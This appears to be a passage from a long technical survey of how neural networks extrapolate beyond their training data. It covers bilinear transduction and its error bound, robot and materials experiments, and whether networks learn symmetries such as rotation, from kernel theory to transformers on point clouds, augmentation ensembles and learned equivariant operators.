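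1. In training, take pairs of training points xᵢ and xⱼ, and adjust the weights so that f(xᵢ − xⱼ) · g(xⱼ) matches yᵢ, the correct output for xᵢ.
2. For a new input, find the training points whose difference from it lies within a small distance ρ of a difference that occurred in training.
3. Choose one of these points at random as the anchor and compute the inner product.

Suppose the training inputs lie between 20 and 40 and the new input is 45, which can be written as anchor 30 plus difference 15. Training paired anchor 30 with differences from −10 to 10, and difference 15 with anchors from 20 to 25. It never paired anchor 30 with difference 15, because their sum lies outside the training range. Both networks therefore receive familiar inputs, but in a new combination.

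This works only up to a certain distance from the training data. No two training inputs are more than 20 apart, so an input above 60 or below 0 has no suitable anchor. In Netanyahu and colleagues' tests, predictions stayed accurate only to about one training-range width beyond the data.

### Three assumptions and an error bound

Imagine an infinite table with a row for every difference and a column for every anchor. Netanyahu and colleagues prove an error bound for it under three assumptions, which correspond to the conditions for completing a finite table:

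- Coverage: training covers three of four blocks. Formally, two distributions over differences and two over anchors combine into four distributions Dᵢⱼ, with D₁₁ + D₁₂ + D₂₁ ≤ κ D_train and D_test ≤ κ (D₁₁ + D₁₂ + D₂₁ + D₂₂) for some finite κ.
- Low rank: the true function has the form h\*(x) = f\*(Δ) · g\*(x′) with p components, and its absolute value never exceeds M.
- Non-degeneracy: within the first block, the p components vary in p independent directions. Formally, the averages of f\*f\*ᵀ and g\*g\*ᵀ over that block have smallest eigenvalues above zero. Let σ² be the product of these two eigenvalues.

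Write R for the mean squared error. If R_train ≤ σ²/(4κ), then

R_test ≤ κ² (1 + 64 M⁴/σ⁴) R_train.

(The main text of the paper defines σ² through the smaller eigenvalue instead of the product, but the proof in the appendix uses the product.)

A small training error therefore guarantees a small error on the unseen combinations, up to a large constant factor. The sum of three probability distributions must be at most κ times a single distribution, so κ is at least 3. Even in the best case, with rank one and M = σ, the factor is 9 · 65 = 585. In practice the error can be much smaller than this bound.

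For the input 45 with anchor 30 and difference 15, the first block could combine anchors from 20 to 25 (a width of 5) with differences from 0 to 10 (a width of 10). For any input e above 40, the two widths add up to at most 20 − e, whichever anchor the method chooses. At 59 they add up to only 1, so the guarantee becomes very weak well before the limit of one training width. The choice of anchor also matters. Anchor 26 and difference 19 give 45 too, but training paired that difference only with anchors between 20 and 21.

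The proof also requires the model to have the same number of components as the true function. A model with more components can fit the three known blocks and still be wrong on the fourth, just as a table of rank two can have any number in its missing entry. Netanyahu and colleagues used 32 components per output in their robot experiments, where nobody knows the true rank, so the theorem explains why the method could work but doesn't guarantee those results.

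### Why waves worked and a polynomial did not

The rank of a known function follows from expanding it in Δ and x′. For a sine wave,

sin(x′ + Δ) = cos Δ · sin x′ + sin Δ · cos x′,

which is a sum of two products, so the rank is 2. The function x sin x has rank 4:

(x′ + Δ) sin(x′ + Δ) = cos Δ · x′ sin x′ + sin Δ · x′ cos x′ + Δ cos Δ · sin x′ + Δ sin Δ · cos x′.

This second function is neither invariant nor equivariant under shifts by 2π. The shift adds 2π sin x to the output, and two inputs with the same output can have different values of sin x, so no fixed transformation of the output can describe the change. A bilinear model with four components can still represent the function exactly.

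Netanyahu and colleagues found that bilinear transduction extrapolated periodic functions well but did poorly on a polynomial of degree 8. They attribute the success to low-rank structure created by the symmetries of periodic functions. But polynomials also have low rank. For example, x² = 1 · x′² + 2Δ · x′ + Δ² · 1 has rank 3, and a polynomial of degree n has rank at most n + 1. Low rank alone therefore does not seem to be enough for good extrapolation.

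That explanation is incomplete, because one of the successful tests used a wave that rises and falls in straight lines. Its sharp corners require infinitely many sine waves, so its exact rank is infinite, whereas the polynomial's rank is at most nine. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023), by three of the same researchers, brings the theory closer to such cases by replacing the assumption of exact low rank with the assumption that successive components gradually weaken, which is typical of real high-dimensional data.

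The two cases differ mainly in how much small errors grow. The polynomial has the leading term x⁸ and equals zero at −1.75, −1, −0.7, −0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. The training inputs lay between −1 and 1, and the test inputs extended up to 0.6 beyond that range on either side. The polynomial's absolute value stays below about 0.62 in the training range and reaches about 3.1 in the test range. This fivefold increase raises M, but the growth of small errors matters more. By a classical result on Chebyshev polynomials, two polynomials of degree 8 that differ by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1 can differ by 2.17 at x = 1.6, where the true value is about 2.64. Even a learner that knew the degree would therefore need extremely accurate training values to predict well at such points.

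The same weakness appears in the theorem through σ. For this polynomial and a test at 1.6, σ is at most about 0.000002, so the bound applies only if the training error is below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Neural networks rarely fit data that precisely. For sin x, with training from 20 to 40, a test at 50 and an anchor at 35, σ can be about 0.4. A training error of 0.0004 is then small enough, even with κ = 100.

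Repeating functions have another advantage. If a wave of any shape has period 3, the differences 15 and 9 have the same effect on every anchor. The network f can learn this from anchors between 20 and 25, which appeared with both differences in training. Training also paired anchor 30 with the difference 9, so the model can infer the result for anchor 30 and the difference 15.

It also extends to the growing wave in Netanyahu and colleagues' tests. That function repeats a fixed shape u with period 3 and multiplies it by the number of completed periods:

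w(x) = ⌊x/3⌋ · u(x mod 3).

The shape consists of a fast sine, a straight line and a piece of a parabola. At 36, 39 and 45, the multipliers are 12, 13 and 15, while the position within the period is the same. Since 15 = 3 · 13 − 2 · 12,

w(45) = 3w(39) − 2w(36).

A bilinear model can learn the matching relation f(15) = 3f(9) − 2f(6) from anchors between 20 and 25 and apply it to anchor 30. The resulting error is at most five times the larger error in the two known values. Bilinear transduction extrapolated the growing wave, while the baselines, including one with built-in equivariance, failed.

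### Robots and new goals

The same method can control a robot if the input contains the robot's current state and goal. Netanyahu and colleagues trained a simulated arm on 1,000 demonstrations with goals on one side of a table and tested it with goals on the other side. In one task the arm reached for the goal, and in another it pushed an object to the goal. They also trained a slider to strike a ball so that it rolled to a target. The ball's mass was between 60 and 130 in training and between 5 and 15 in the test. In the last task, a simulated hand with many joints carried a ball to new positions. The table gives the average final error, with settings varied over several network sizes.

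| Model | Reach | Push | Slider | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.007 | 0.258 | 0.609 | 0.337 |
| Standard network | 0.036 | 0.258 | 0.469 | 0.331 |
| DeepSets | 0.190 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.521 |
| Anchor and difference in a standard network | 0.036 | 0.159 | 0.495 | 0.409 |
| Bilinear transduction | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Expert that gave the demonstrations | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.105 | 0.035 |

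DeepSets processes the state and the goal in separate networks, adds the results and passes the sum to another network. Its error on the pushing task was ten times that of bilinear transduction. A standard network given the anchor and the difference also had a large error (0.159), so subtraction was not enough without the inner product.

The reaching task was too easy to distinguish the methods, since a linear model did just as well. The hand results were unstable. In a separate test with one network size, the error averaged 0.198 over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.255. Adding a layer of periodic activations raised the error for the slider and the hand, and removed the method's lead on both.

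Netanyahu and colleagues discuss transformers and graph networks but did not use either as a baseline. Their experiments therefore show an advantage over standard networks and DeepSets, not over general architectures as a whole.

One experiment compared bilinear transduction with a tensor field network, which has rotations and shifts in space built in, on the task of finding where a robot should grasp a mug, bottle or teapot. At new orientations the two methods had similar errors (0.010 for bilinear transduction and 0.009 for the tensor field network on mugs). At new sizes, which the built-in symmetry does not cover, bilinear transduction had a much lower error on teapots (0.003 against 0.093). But a linear model also had an error of 0.003 on the resized teapots, and at new orientations it was at least as accurate as both other methods on all three objects. The input summarised each object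 in twelve numbers, which probably made the task almost linear.

When all three objects appeared together with new orientations, positions and sizes, the linear model's error rose to 0.143, compared with 0.018 for bilinear transduction. This is better evidence for the method, although its training relied on object labels to compare mugs only with mugs and bottles only with bottles.

### Choosing a useful difference

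The method needs labels because subtraction must capture a change that means the same thing for different anchors. In a separate test with one network size, comparing all objects with each other gave an error of 0.068, while comparing only objects of the same kind gave 0.027. Netanyahu and colleagues also trained a second bilinear model, using 600 labelled pairs, to decide which pairs to compare. This version, which they named weighted transduction, reached an error of 0.024.

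Photographs are harder still. If a cup stands on the left in one picture and on the right in another, subtracting the pixels leaves two cup-shaped patches, which depend on the cup's colour and the background as well as on how far it moved. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the outputs of an image network that earlier researchers had trained on other data. It keeps the network's weights fixed so that differences in training and testing use the same scale. Gupta worked on both this paper and the original method.

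Their model can also handle tasks that have several good solutions. If some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a model that minimises squared error may learn the average and steer into the obstacle. Jung and colleagues use flow matching, in which a network gradually moves random noise towards a suitable sequence of actions and can produce either path. They apply the bilinear restriction to the direction in which the network moves the noise at each step, instead of to the final action.

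In simulated tasks with unfamiliar goals, the new method succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the original bilinear transduction and 30% for a standard flow-matching policy. On two tasks with real robots, the rates were 50%, 39% and 18%. The new method also beat an equivariant policy whose geometric rule the researchers had tuned for each task.

Experiments that removed or changed parts of the system show how much its success depends on the representation and the anchor. Training the image network from scratch reduced success on unfamiliar goals from 76% to 45%. Learned anchors gave 81%, compared with 67% for anchors from the same time step and 66% for random ones. The number of bilinear components made little difference, so a particular rank is less likely to explain the gains.

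Jung and colleagues also supply part of the missing comparison with transformers. Replacing the multilayer networks in the standard policy with a transformer lowered its success on unfamiliar goals from 30% to 20%, while the same change raised the bilinear policy's success from 59% to 69%. All these versions succeeded at least 94% of the time on familiar goals, so the standard transformer had learned the task but mostly failed to extrapolate. The policies were trained on a limited set of demonstrations, so the result may not hold for transformers trained on far larger and more varied data.

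The experiments also supported the theorem's main practical prediction. Saved versions of the bilinear policy that had lower error on held-out familiar examples usually had lower error on unfamiliar ones too. The standard policy showed no consistent relation between the two errors. Engineers may therefore be able to choose a good version of a bilinear policy without first collecting tests outside the training range.

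A separate group, Song, Lee and Kim (2024), applied bilinear transduction to offline reinforcement learning in *Compositional Conservatism*. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to act from recorded experience without new trials. They had more trouble with the original way of choosing anchors, so they trained a second policy that uses a learned model of the environment to move step by step from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one. The state where it stops becomes the anchor.

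Adding this to four existing algorithms raised their average scores on simulated walking and hopping tasks by 0.3 to 4.2 points. The gains varied a lot between tasks, and one algorithm improved on only three of nine. Learned anchors raised the average score of an algorithm called CQL from 61.6 without anchors to 64.0. When Song and colleagues replaced the learned anchors with an adapted version of Netanyahu and colleagues' rule, the score fell to 48.4.

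This is a reason for caution about the anchor rule, but it does not directly refute the original method. To save computation, Song and colleagues considered only 30 randomly chosen anchors at a time. They also passed the inner product through another network, which removes the bilinear structure that the theorem requires. Their benchmark measures overall performance, so it does not isolate performance on states outside the support of the data.

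### Materials with exceptional properties

Chemists often search for materials better than any they already know, such as a solid that is unusually hard to compress. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) tested bilinear transduction on this problem. They held out the 5% of materials or molecules in each dataset with the highest values of a property, trained on most of the rest, and predicted the held-out values.

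The anchors work as chemical analogies. For example, to predict the stiffness of B₄ReU, the model used BiHoPd as its anchor. The difference between BiHoPd and B₄ReU resembled the difference between two training compounds, BiDyPd and B₄ReTh. An analogy can therefore connect compounds with few elements in common, provided that the numerical descriptions of the elements capture the relevant chemistry.

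Outside the training range, bilinear transduction had the lowest average error on 10 of 12 properties of solids and on all four properties of molecules, though some of the differences were small. For resistance to compression in one dataset, its error was 47.4 gigapascals, against 59.3 for CrabNet, a leading attention-based network. Within the training range, however, CrabNet was more accurate on all 12 properties of solids, with an error of 8.0 gigapascals on resistance to compression, against 13.1 for bilinear transduction. Bilinear transduction is therefore more useful for finding extreme candidates than as a general replacement for models like CrabNet.

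It also missed many of those candidates. On a second dataset of the same property, it placed 49.8% of the exceptional materials above the training range, compared with 31.1% for CrabNet. For the strength of steels, neither method placed any of the exceptional steels above the training range.

Two features of the study weaken its support for the original theory. For one of the three collections of solids, Segal and colleagues reported the network settings that gave the lowest error on the exceptional materials. This favours their method, although they found that the settings mattered little. More fundamentally, the test only ensured that the outputs fell outside the training range. The inputs may not have, because a material can have an exceptional property even if its description resembles those in training. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not fully apply here.

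### From inputs to whole tasks

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to whole functions. Suppose an engineer has recorded cannon shots at speeds from 30 to 60 and needs the path of a shot at 65. The method takes the known path at 60 as the anchor and applies the change that an increase of 5 caused elsewhere in the data. A neural network learns how to combine the anchor and the change, without the bilinear restriction.

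They tested it on families of functions whose settings lay outside the training range, giving it a few example points from each new function. The mean squared error fell from 0.28 for a standard network to 0.051 on waves with a trend, and from 2.86 to 1.53 on cubic polynomials. This is consistent with the poor result on the degree-8 polynomial, because there the model had to extend a single curve, whereas here it had seen many other cubics and had to extrapolate their settings.

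Ousherovitch and Wang also fine-tuned language models to combine known operations on text, such as removing vowels and reversing a word. On 200 unseen combinations, accuracy was 19.8% with standard fine-tuning, 30.2% with step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over 16 attempts, and 45.3% with their method. When they told the model which operations to combine, accuracy rose to 76.0%, so much of the remaining error came from choosing the wrong operations.

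For such combinations, the training data must include labels that specify how the tasks relate. The new task must also differ from a known one by a change that occurred in training. The same limit kept the one-dimensional predictions within one training width of the data. Ousherovitch and Wang suggest applying several changes in succession to go further, but errors can then accumulate.

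## Can a general network learn a symmetry and apply it where it was never shown?

Equivariant layers, periodic features and bilinear transduction all work because a designer decided in advance what should carry over from one input to another. A general network has to learn this from its training data. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, compare this to a child who turns toys in every direction but sees heavy furniture in only a few positions. A child who has learned from the toys how turning changes an object's appearance should recognise an overturned wardrobe.

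Experiments on whether general networks can learn a symmetry and apply it where it was never shown seem to contradict each other. Networks trained on rotated digits failed, while small transformers trained on rotated three-dimensional shapes succeeded, even for larger rotations than those in training.

### Rotated digits with one pose missing

Perin and Deny used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and in their main test rotated every image by multiples of 45 degrees. The training set had nine digits in all eight poses and the tenth in only seven. If the tenth digit was 5, the set had rotated 5s and other digits upright but no upright 5s, so an upright 5 was an unseen combination. They trained a multilayer network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as its items, and repeated the test with a pose missing from each digit in turn.

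All three networks did well on new images in poses that training had covered. Their accuracy was far lower on the missing pose, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not raise it, so there was no sign of grokking. Training on more closely spaced angles helped, and with enough of them the networks recognised the missing pose. But accuracy rose gradually with the number of angles, without the jump one might expect if a network had learned the rotational symmetry.

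### Why the other digits do not help

The explanation starts from a known result about networks with extremely wide layers. In the limit of infinite width, with a common scaling of the starting weights, the average prediction of such networks is the same as that of a simpler method called kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) is a number that measures how similar two inputs are, and here the architecture fixes it before training starts. The prediction for a new input x is

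f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the coefficients aᵢ make the formula reproduce the training labels.

Take the smallest possible case, with digit A labelled +1, digit B labelled −1, and two poses of each. Every image has similarity 1 to itself, s to the other pose of the same digit, and c to both images of the other digit. The similarity matrix is then

| | A upright | B upright | A inverted | B inverted |
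|---|---|---|---|---|
| A upright | 1 | c | s | c |
| B upright | c | 1 | c | s |
| A inverted | s | c | 1 | c |
| B inverted | c | s | c | 1 |

The matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with wrap-around, as in the convolution on a ring of four numbers. It has this form because rotating two images by the same angle does not change their similarity, so for a single digit the similarity depends only on the difference between the angles.

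Multiplying a circulant matrix by a wave that fits evenly around the ring gives back the same wave times a constant, called an eigenvalue. With four images, the waves and their eigenvalues are:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1 + 2c + s
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1 − s
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1 − 2c + s

The labels alternate between +1 and −1, so they are exactly the last wave. If we leave out one image and predict its label from the rest, a standard identity gives the error as (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, up to sign, where K is the full similarity matrix and y is the list of labels. Because y is one of the waves, K⁻¹ simply divides it by its eigenvalue, λ_alt. Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is the mean of the inverse eigenvalues. The error is therefore

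error = (1/λ_alt) / mean(1/λ).

An error below 1 leaves the prediction with the correct sign, and an error above 1 puts the image in the wrong class. Some values show what matters:

| c (other digit) | s (same digit, other pose) | Error | Prediction for a missing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | approaching 1 | approaching 0 | approaching 1 |

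In the first row, the missing A looks more like B than like its own other pose, and the prediction is wrong. In the second, the classes are just far enough apart for a correct prediction. In the third, the orbit is denser, meaning that the poses of one digit lie closer together, as they naturally do for a 0, which looks much the same upside down. Smaller steps between angles have a similar effect on any digit because each pose then has near neighbours with the same label, which is why the networks succeeded with more angles.

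The images of B affect the prediction only through their similarities. Under the formula, the fact that two poses of B share a label doesn't count as evidence that two poses of A should. When Perin and Deny extend the theory to ten digits, they count the missing pose as correct only if its class scores higher than every other class, so another fully rotated digit only adds a competing class.

The last row corresponds to a built-in symmetry. A convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end treats an image and its shifted copies as identical, so s = 1 for shifts. On shifted digits this network had only rounding error, while a convolutional network with an ordinary final layer generalised poorly.

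Real digits don't fit the theory perfectly because the poses of two different digits do not interleave evenly. Perin and Deny therefore average the similarity matrix along its diagonals to make it circulant, though they say they cannot justify this step in advance. The formula still closely matched the exact kernel error for pairs of digits in most architectures, and it roughly followed the accuracy of ordinary trained networks as the number of angles grew. The main exception was the convolutional network with final averaging, which also had low errors on rotated digits, although its design does not include rotation. Perin and Deny speculate that it uses small local patterns shared by the rotated versions of a digit.

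A more basic limit is that the kernel stays fixed, whereas training a network of ordinary width also changes which inputs it treats as similar, a process called feature learning. Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that networks with strong feature learning would learn the symmetry.

### Partial transfer between objects

Similar failures occur when some classes just have fewer examples than others. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on Japanese characters, with 4,828 images of the most common character and five of the rarest. In one dataset, they rotated each image by a random angle. The classifiers' answers stayed fairly stable when the researchers rotated common characters, but changed much more for rare ones. This pattern persisted when every character had the same number of original images and only the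 number of rotated versions differed, so the cause was mostly that the classifiers saw too few different rotations of the rare characters.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate network to generate transformed versions of an image without being told its class. The network learned to thicken and thin the strokes of even the rarest characters, and training the classifier on the generated images improved its accuracy on rare classes. A network can therefore transfer a transformation from one class to another when it is trained to produce that transformation. They did not try this with rotation, because they knew of no generator of this type that had learned to rotate images.

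Some ordinary classifiers transfer rotations from one object to another. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 objects apart, such as 50 models of aeroplane. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in all orientations, and the rest only in a narrow range. With the total number of images held constant, accuracy on the restricted objects at their missing orientations rose as more of the other objects appeared in all orientations. This happened in convolutional networks and in a vision transformer, but only for orientations that amount to turning a familiar picture in its own plane. Accuracy did not improve in the same way when an aeroplane was turned to show its unfamiliar underside.

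A fixed kernel does not easily explain this result, because in a fixed kernel extra objects only add competitors. Cooper and colleagues propose that some units respond to features that familiar and unfamiliar objects share, and that these units become tolerant to rotation through training on the fully covered objects, which would be feature learning. Aeroplanes have more parts in common than digits do, and the training set contained 4,000 images of each object, so it is unclear which difference from the digit experiment matters most.

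### Transformers and transformed point clouds

Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide the most favourable evidence in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* They trained a transformer with about 51,000 weights, two blocks and no position encoding to classify point clouds (sets of points on the surface of an object). For each training object, they added a limited number of transformed copies. Their question matters in practice because the designers of some molecular models, including AlphaFold 3, have replaced built-in equivariance with augmentation.

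One dataset had five classes: a sphere, a ring, a double ring, two separate spheres and two linked rings. Stretching or shearing these shapes does not change their class, so the labels were valid for every transformation in the study. The transformer needed few copies to become nearly invariant to shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For general linear maps, which can also stretch and shear, it needed many more copies and still did worse. On ModelNet10, which contains ten kinds of household object, shifts and changes of scale were easiest, rotations took more copies, and combinations such as a rotation plus a shift were harder.

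Santos-Escriche and colleagues then tested larger transformations than those used in training. Training used rotations of up to 90 degrees, and the test used rotations of 90 to 180 degrees. For shifts, the training range was up to 1.5 units and the test range was 1.5 to 3 units, for objects with coordinates between −1 and 1. For enlargements, the training range was up to 1.5 times and the test range was 1.5 to 2 times. The transformer remained largely invariant to these larger transformations.

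They compared the transformer with two other networks of about the same size. DeepSets, which here processed each point separately before adding the results, did worst, and its accuracy was close to guessing on the larger shifts. PointNet also processes points separately, but it includes small networks that predict a matrix and multiply all the points by it, which can turn an object to a standard orientation. PointNet was slightly more accurate than the transformer on rotations, while the transformer was slightly more accurate on large shifts and much closer to invariant. A likely reason is that multiplying coordinates by a matrix can rotate or stretch an object but cannot undo a shift.

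### How the transformers became invariant

For rotations, the mechanism is in the attention scores. The score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢᵀBxⱼ, up to a constant, where B combines the query and key weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which no rotation changes. The trained B does not have to be an exact multiple of the identity, because attention depends only on the differences between one point's scores. The trained transformers' attention weights hardly changed when Santos-Escriche and colleagues rotated unfamiliar objects.

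For shifts, the network seems to choose a landmark. If every point attends to the same point x₁ and the network subtracts it, a shift by t cancels:

(xᵢ + t) − (x₁ + t) = xᵢ − x₁.

The trained attention did concentrate on a single point, often the same one after a shift. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, and the attention output pointed away from the values on that connection, as subtraction requires. When the researchers removed the residual connections from a simplified model, it could no longer both solve the task and be invariant to shifts.

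Layer normalisation, a standard component that subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by its standard deviation, removes most changes of scale. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). The residual connection bypasses this step and still carries the original size, but in the trained networks the attention output was much larger, so the residual connection had little effect.

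All three mechanisms use parts that every standard transformer has. A shear changes inner products, and no standard component undoes it, which fits the poor results on general linear maps. The results therefore do not show that the transformer can learn arbitrary symmetries. Training succeeded where the architecture already contained a suitable operation, as with the graph networks that took a minimum to find shortest paths.

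Combinations of rotations and shifts are harder, even though a network exactly invariant to each would also be invariant to both together. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest three causes. Rotations and shifts together have six degrees of freedom instead of three, so the same number of copies samples the possibilities more sparsely. The mechanisms for handling each may also need to use the same attention and residual paths in different ways, and small errors in each can compound. Adding attention heads did not solve the problem.

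### What full augmentation guarantees

In the point-cloud experiments, every category had transformed copies over the same range, so the transformers had to extend a symmetry to larger transformations but never from one category to another. Perin and Deny tested transfer between categories. The inputs also differ, because rotating a point cloud applies one matrix to every item, whereas rotating a picture moves ink from one patch to another. A vision transformer therefore cannot use the inner-product mechanism in the same way.

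Kernel theory can explain both the success of complete augmentation and the failure with one missing pose. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, used it to analyse ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained from different random starting weights. Suppose the training set contains every rotated copy of every image with the same label. Since only the relative angle matters in a multilayer network's kernel,

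f(gx) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(gx, xᵢ) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, g⁻¹xᵢ).

Rotating all the training images by g⁻¹ only reorders the set. All copies of an image have the same coefficient, so the sum does not change and f(gx) = f(x). If the upright 5s are missing, some rotated training images have no counterpart in the set, and the argument fails.

With complete augmentation, the result holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set. As with built-in equivariance, this guarantees consistent predictions, but not accurate ones.

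Gerken and Kessel prove that the average prediction of infinitely many infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant when they are trained with augmentation over a finite group. With finitely many networks, some random variation remains, and halving it takes about four times as many networks. For a continuous group of rotations, augmentation can cover only some of the angles, and the remaining error is at most proportional to the gap between the covered angles.

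Individual networks in the ensemble need not be equivariant. On a small physics problem with four rotations, single networks' predictions for inputs far from the training data varied by 82% of a typical energy, compared with about 0.8% for a large ensemble. In another test, convolutional networks trained on rotated pictures of clothing classified digits in 16 orientations. An ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer as for the unrotated digit in 15.2 of the 16 orientations on average. A network with built-in rotational symmetry scored 15.1 rather than 16 because rotating a pixel grid by 22.5 degrees is inexact. A single network trained with augmentation scored 12.8.

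*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the need for infinite width and allows random augmentation during ordinary training. The proof pairs each network with a transformed counterpart. If both are equally likely at the start, training on augmented data keeps them equally likely, and their departures from the symmetry cancel when the ensemble is averaged. This requires that the starting weights have a symmetric distribution and that the architecture not favour one orientation, as a convolutional filter does if its permitted weights form a lopsided pattern. The symmetry group must also be compact, so the result covers rotations but not unlimited shifts.

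*Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) brings single networks closer to the symmetry by combining augmentation with a penalty on the distance between the weights and the nearest equivariant ones, and obtains equivariant models in a small experiment. It is less clear how well a single network's learned invariance carries over to new kinds of data. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025), small networks trained on augmented digits were almost as invariant on a completely different dataset as on digits, but the paper also cites a 2023 study that suggests the opposite.

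### Learning the transformation as an operator

Full augmentation requires someone who knows the whole group and can generate every transformed copy. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, try to learn the transformation from a limited range of examples. An encoder E turns an image into a code of 70 numbers, and a matrix φ represents one step of rotation, here 36 degrees. Training pushes the two towards

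E(image rotated by k steps) = φᵏ E(image),

so that multiplying by φ⁻ᵏ recovers the code of the upright image.

In training, the method takes two copies of a digit, each rotated by a known number of steps, and undoes each rotation in the code. It penalises any difference between the two results and trains a classifier on one of them. The training rotations go only two steps in either direction. A half-turn is five steps, but the model can undo it by applying the inverse of the same matrix five times. In the test the number of steps is unknown, so the method tries every possible number and chooses the one whose result best matches a set of 2,000 reference codes.

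Dinh and Deny compared a fixed operator, which shifts blocks of the code around a ring, with a learned one. They used digits on a random chequerboard background and left out the 9 because it looks like a 6 when upside down. Training shifts were at most four pixels. The table shows the percentage of digits classified correctly when the model had to infer the transformation.

| Transformation | No operator | Fixed operator | Learned operator |
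|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 77.3 | 86.8 | 85.4 |
| Half-turn (untrained) | 25.6 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| No horizontal shift | 89.5 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| Horizontal shift of 14 pixels (untrained) | 28.3 | 89.6 | 71.7 |
| No vertical shift | 83.3 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Vertical shift of 14 pixels (untrained) | 16.7 | 93.7 | 91.4 |

When the researchers supplied the true rotation, both operators reached about 96% accuracy at a half-turn, so most of the remaining error there came from estimating the angle. For the large horizontal shift, the learned operator reached only 83.7% even with the true shift, so the operator itself had become inaccurate.

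The method also handled unseen pairs of shifts. Training moved digits horizontally or vertically but never both, and the test combined the two. Accuracy fell rapidly outside the training region without an operator but stayed high for most pairs with either one. This test is easier than the one in the table because the procedure for pairs assumes that the shifts are known.

Learning the operator still takes considerable help. Someone must supply the number of steps between training copies, and a penalty pushes φ⁷⁰ towards the identity. Dinh and Deny call this a weak assumption because 70 is much larger than the true periods, but it also requires 70 to be a multiple of them. That holds for both rotations (period 10) and shifts (period 14), but the penalty would conflict with a period of 12. Every digit appeared with the same range of transformations in training, so the experiment tests larger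 transformations and new pairs, not transfer from one digit to another.

Dinh and Deny acknowledge that nobody has yet shown such methods to work outside the training range on large, complex datasets. They have no theory of how far an operator stays accurate beyond its training range, and they don't know which layer should contain it or what mathematical form it should take. One linear layer was enough for two-dimensional rotations and shifts, but rotating a three-dimensional object in depth may require many layers.

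An earlier method, from *Unsupervised Learning of Equivariant Structure from Sequences* (Miyato, Koyama and Fukumizu, 2022), doesn't need the step labels. It trains on short sequences in which an object keeps changing in the same way, such as turning at constant speed. Speeds and objects can differ between sequences. For each sequence, the method finds the matrix that best maps each image's code to the next, then uses that matrix to predict later images.

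Under certain conditions on the group and the encoder, their theory guarantees that the same rotation has the same matrix at every starting angle of one object. For two different objects, it guarantees only that the matrices are the same up to a change of coordinates. In their experiments, the matrices also agreed across objects, although the training objective did not require it.

### A test for large pretrained models

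Perin and Deny cite a 2025 study in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than most vision-language models did. Newer models may do better, but a high score would not show that they had learned rotation as a general rule, because their training data may include many objects in those poses, such as overturned chairs.

A decisive experiment could adapt the design of Cooper and colleagues. Researchers would generate objects that cannot have occurred in the pretraining data and fine-tune a large model to name them, showing some objects at every angle and the others at only a few. They would then increase the number of objects shown at every angle while keeping the angles, the total number of images and the similarity between objects the same. Accuracy at the missing angles should improve if learning transfers between objects, but not if the kernel is fixed.

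The experiment also needs a transformation that the model cannot have learned in pretraining. One option is a fixed scrambling of the pixels that restores every image after eight repetitions. Its repetitions form a group, just as eight rotations do, but the scrambling does not occur in photographs. Training the same architecture from random weights would show how much pretraining contributes. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) provides scores that researchers could use to measure how far each layer preserves or ignores a geometric change. In a standard image classifier, augmentation raised the deepest layer's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41.

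If extra objects improve accuracy only for rotations, the model is reusing a symmetry that it acquired in pretraining or that suits its architecture. If they also improve accuracy for the scrambling, the model can learn a new symmetry from some objects and apply it to others.

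## Does training on more varied combinations replace built-in structure?

Designers can write down the symmetry group for rotations or shifts, but many regularities have no obvious geometric group. A red circle shares its colour with a red square and its shape with a blue circle, yet no rotation or shift turns one into another. Operations carried out in sequence, such as sorting letters and then keeping only the vowels, also lack an obvious geometric group. Designers can sometimes build in the structure anyway, as they did for the interchangeable verbs in SCAN. They can instead train an ordinary network on more combinations.

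### How to hold out a combination

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* arranges combinations in a grid, for example with a row for each colour and a column for each shape. Each property can take n values, and each value occurs in k training cells. With n = 4 and k = 2, training covers 8 of the 16 cells. Each cell contains many images, which also vary in properties the network does not have to identify, such as position or background.

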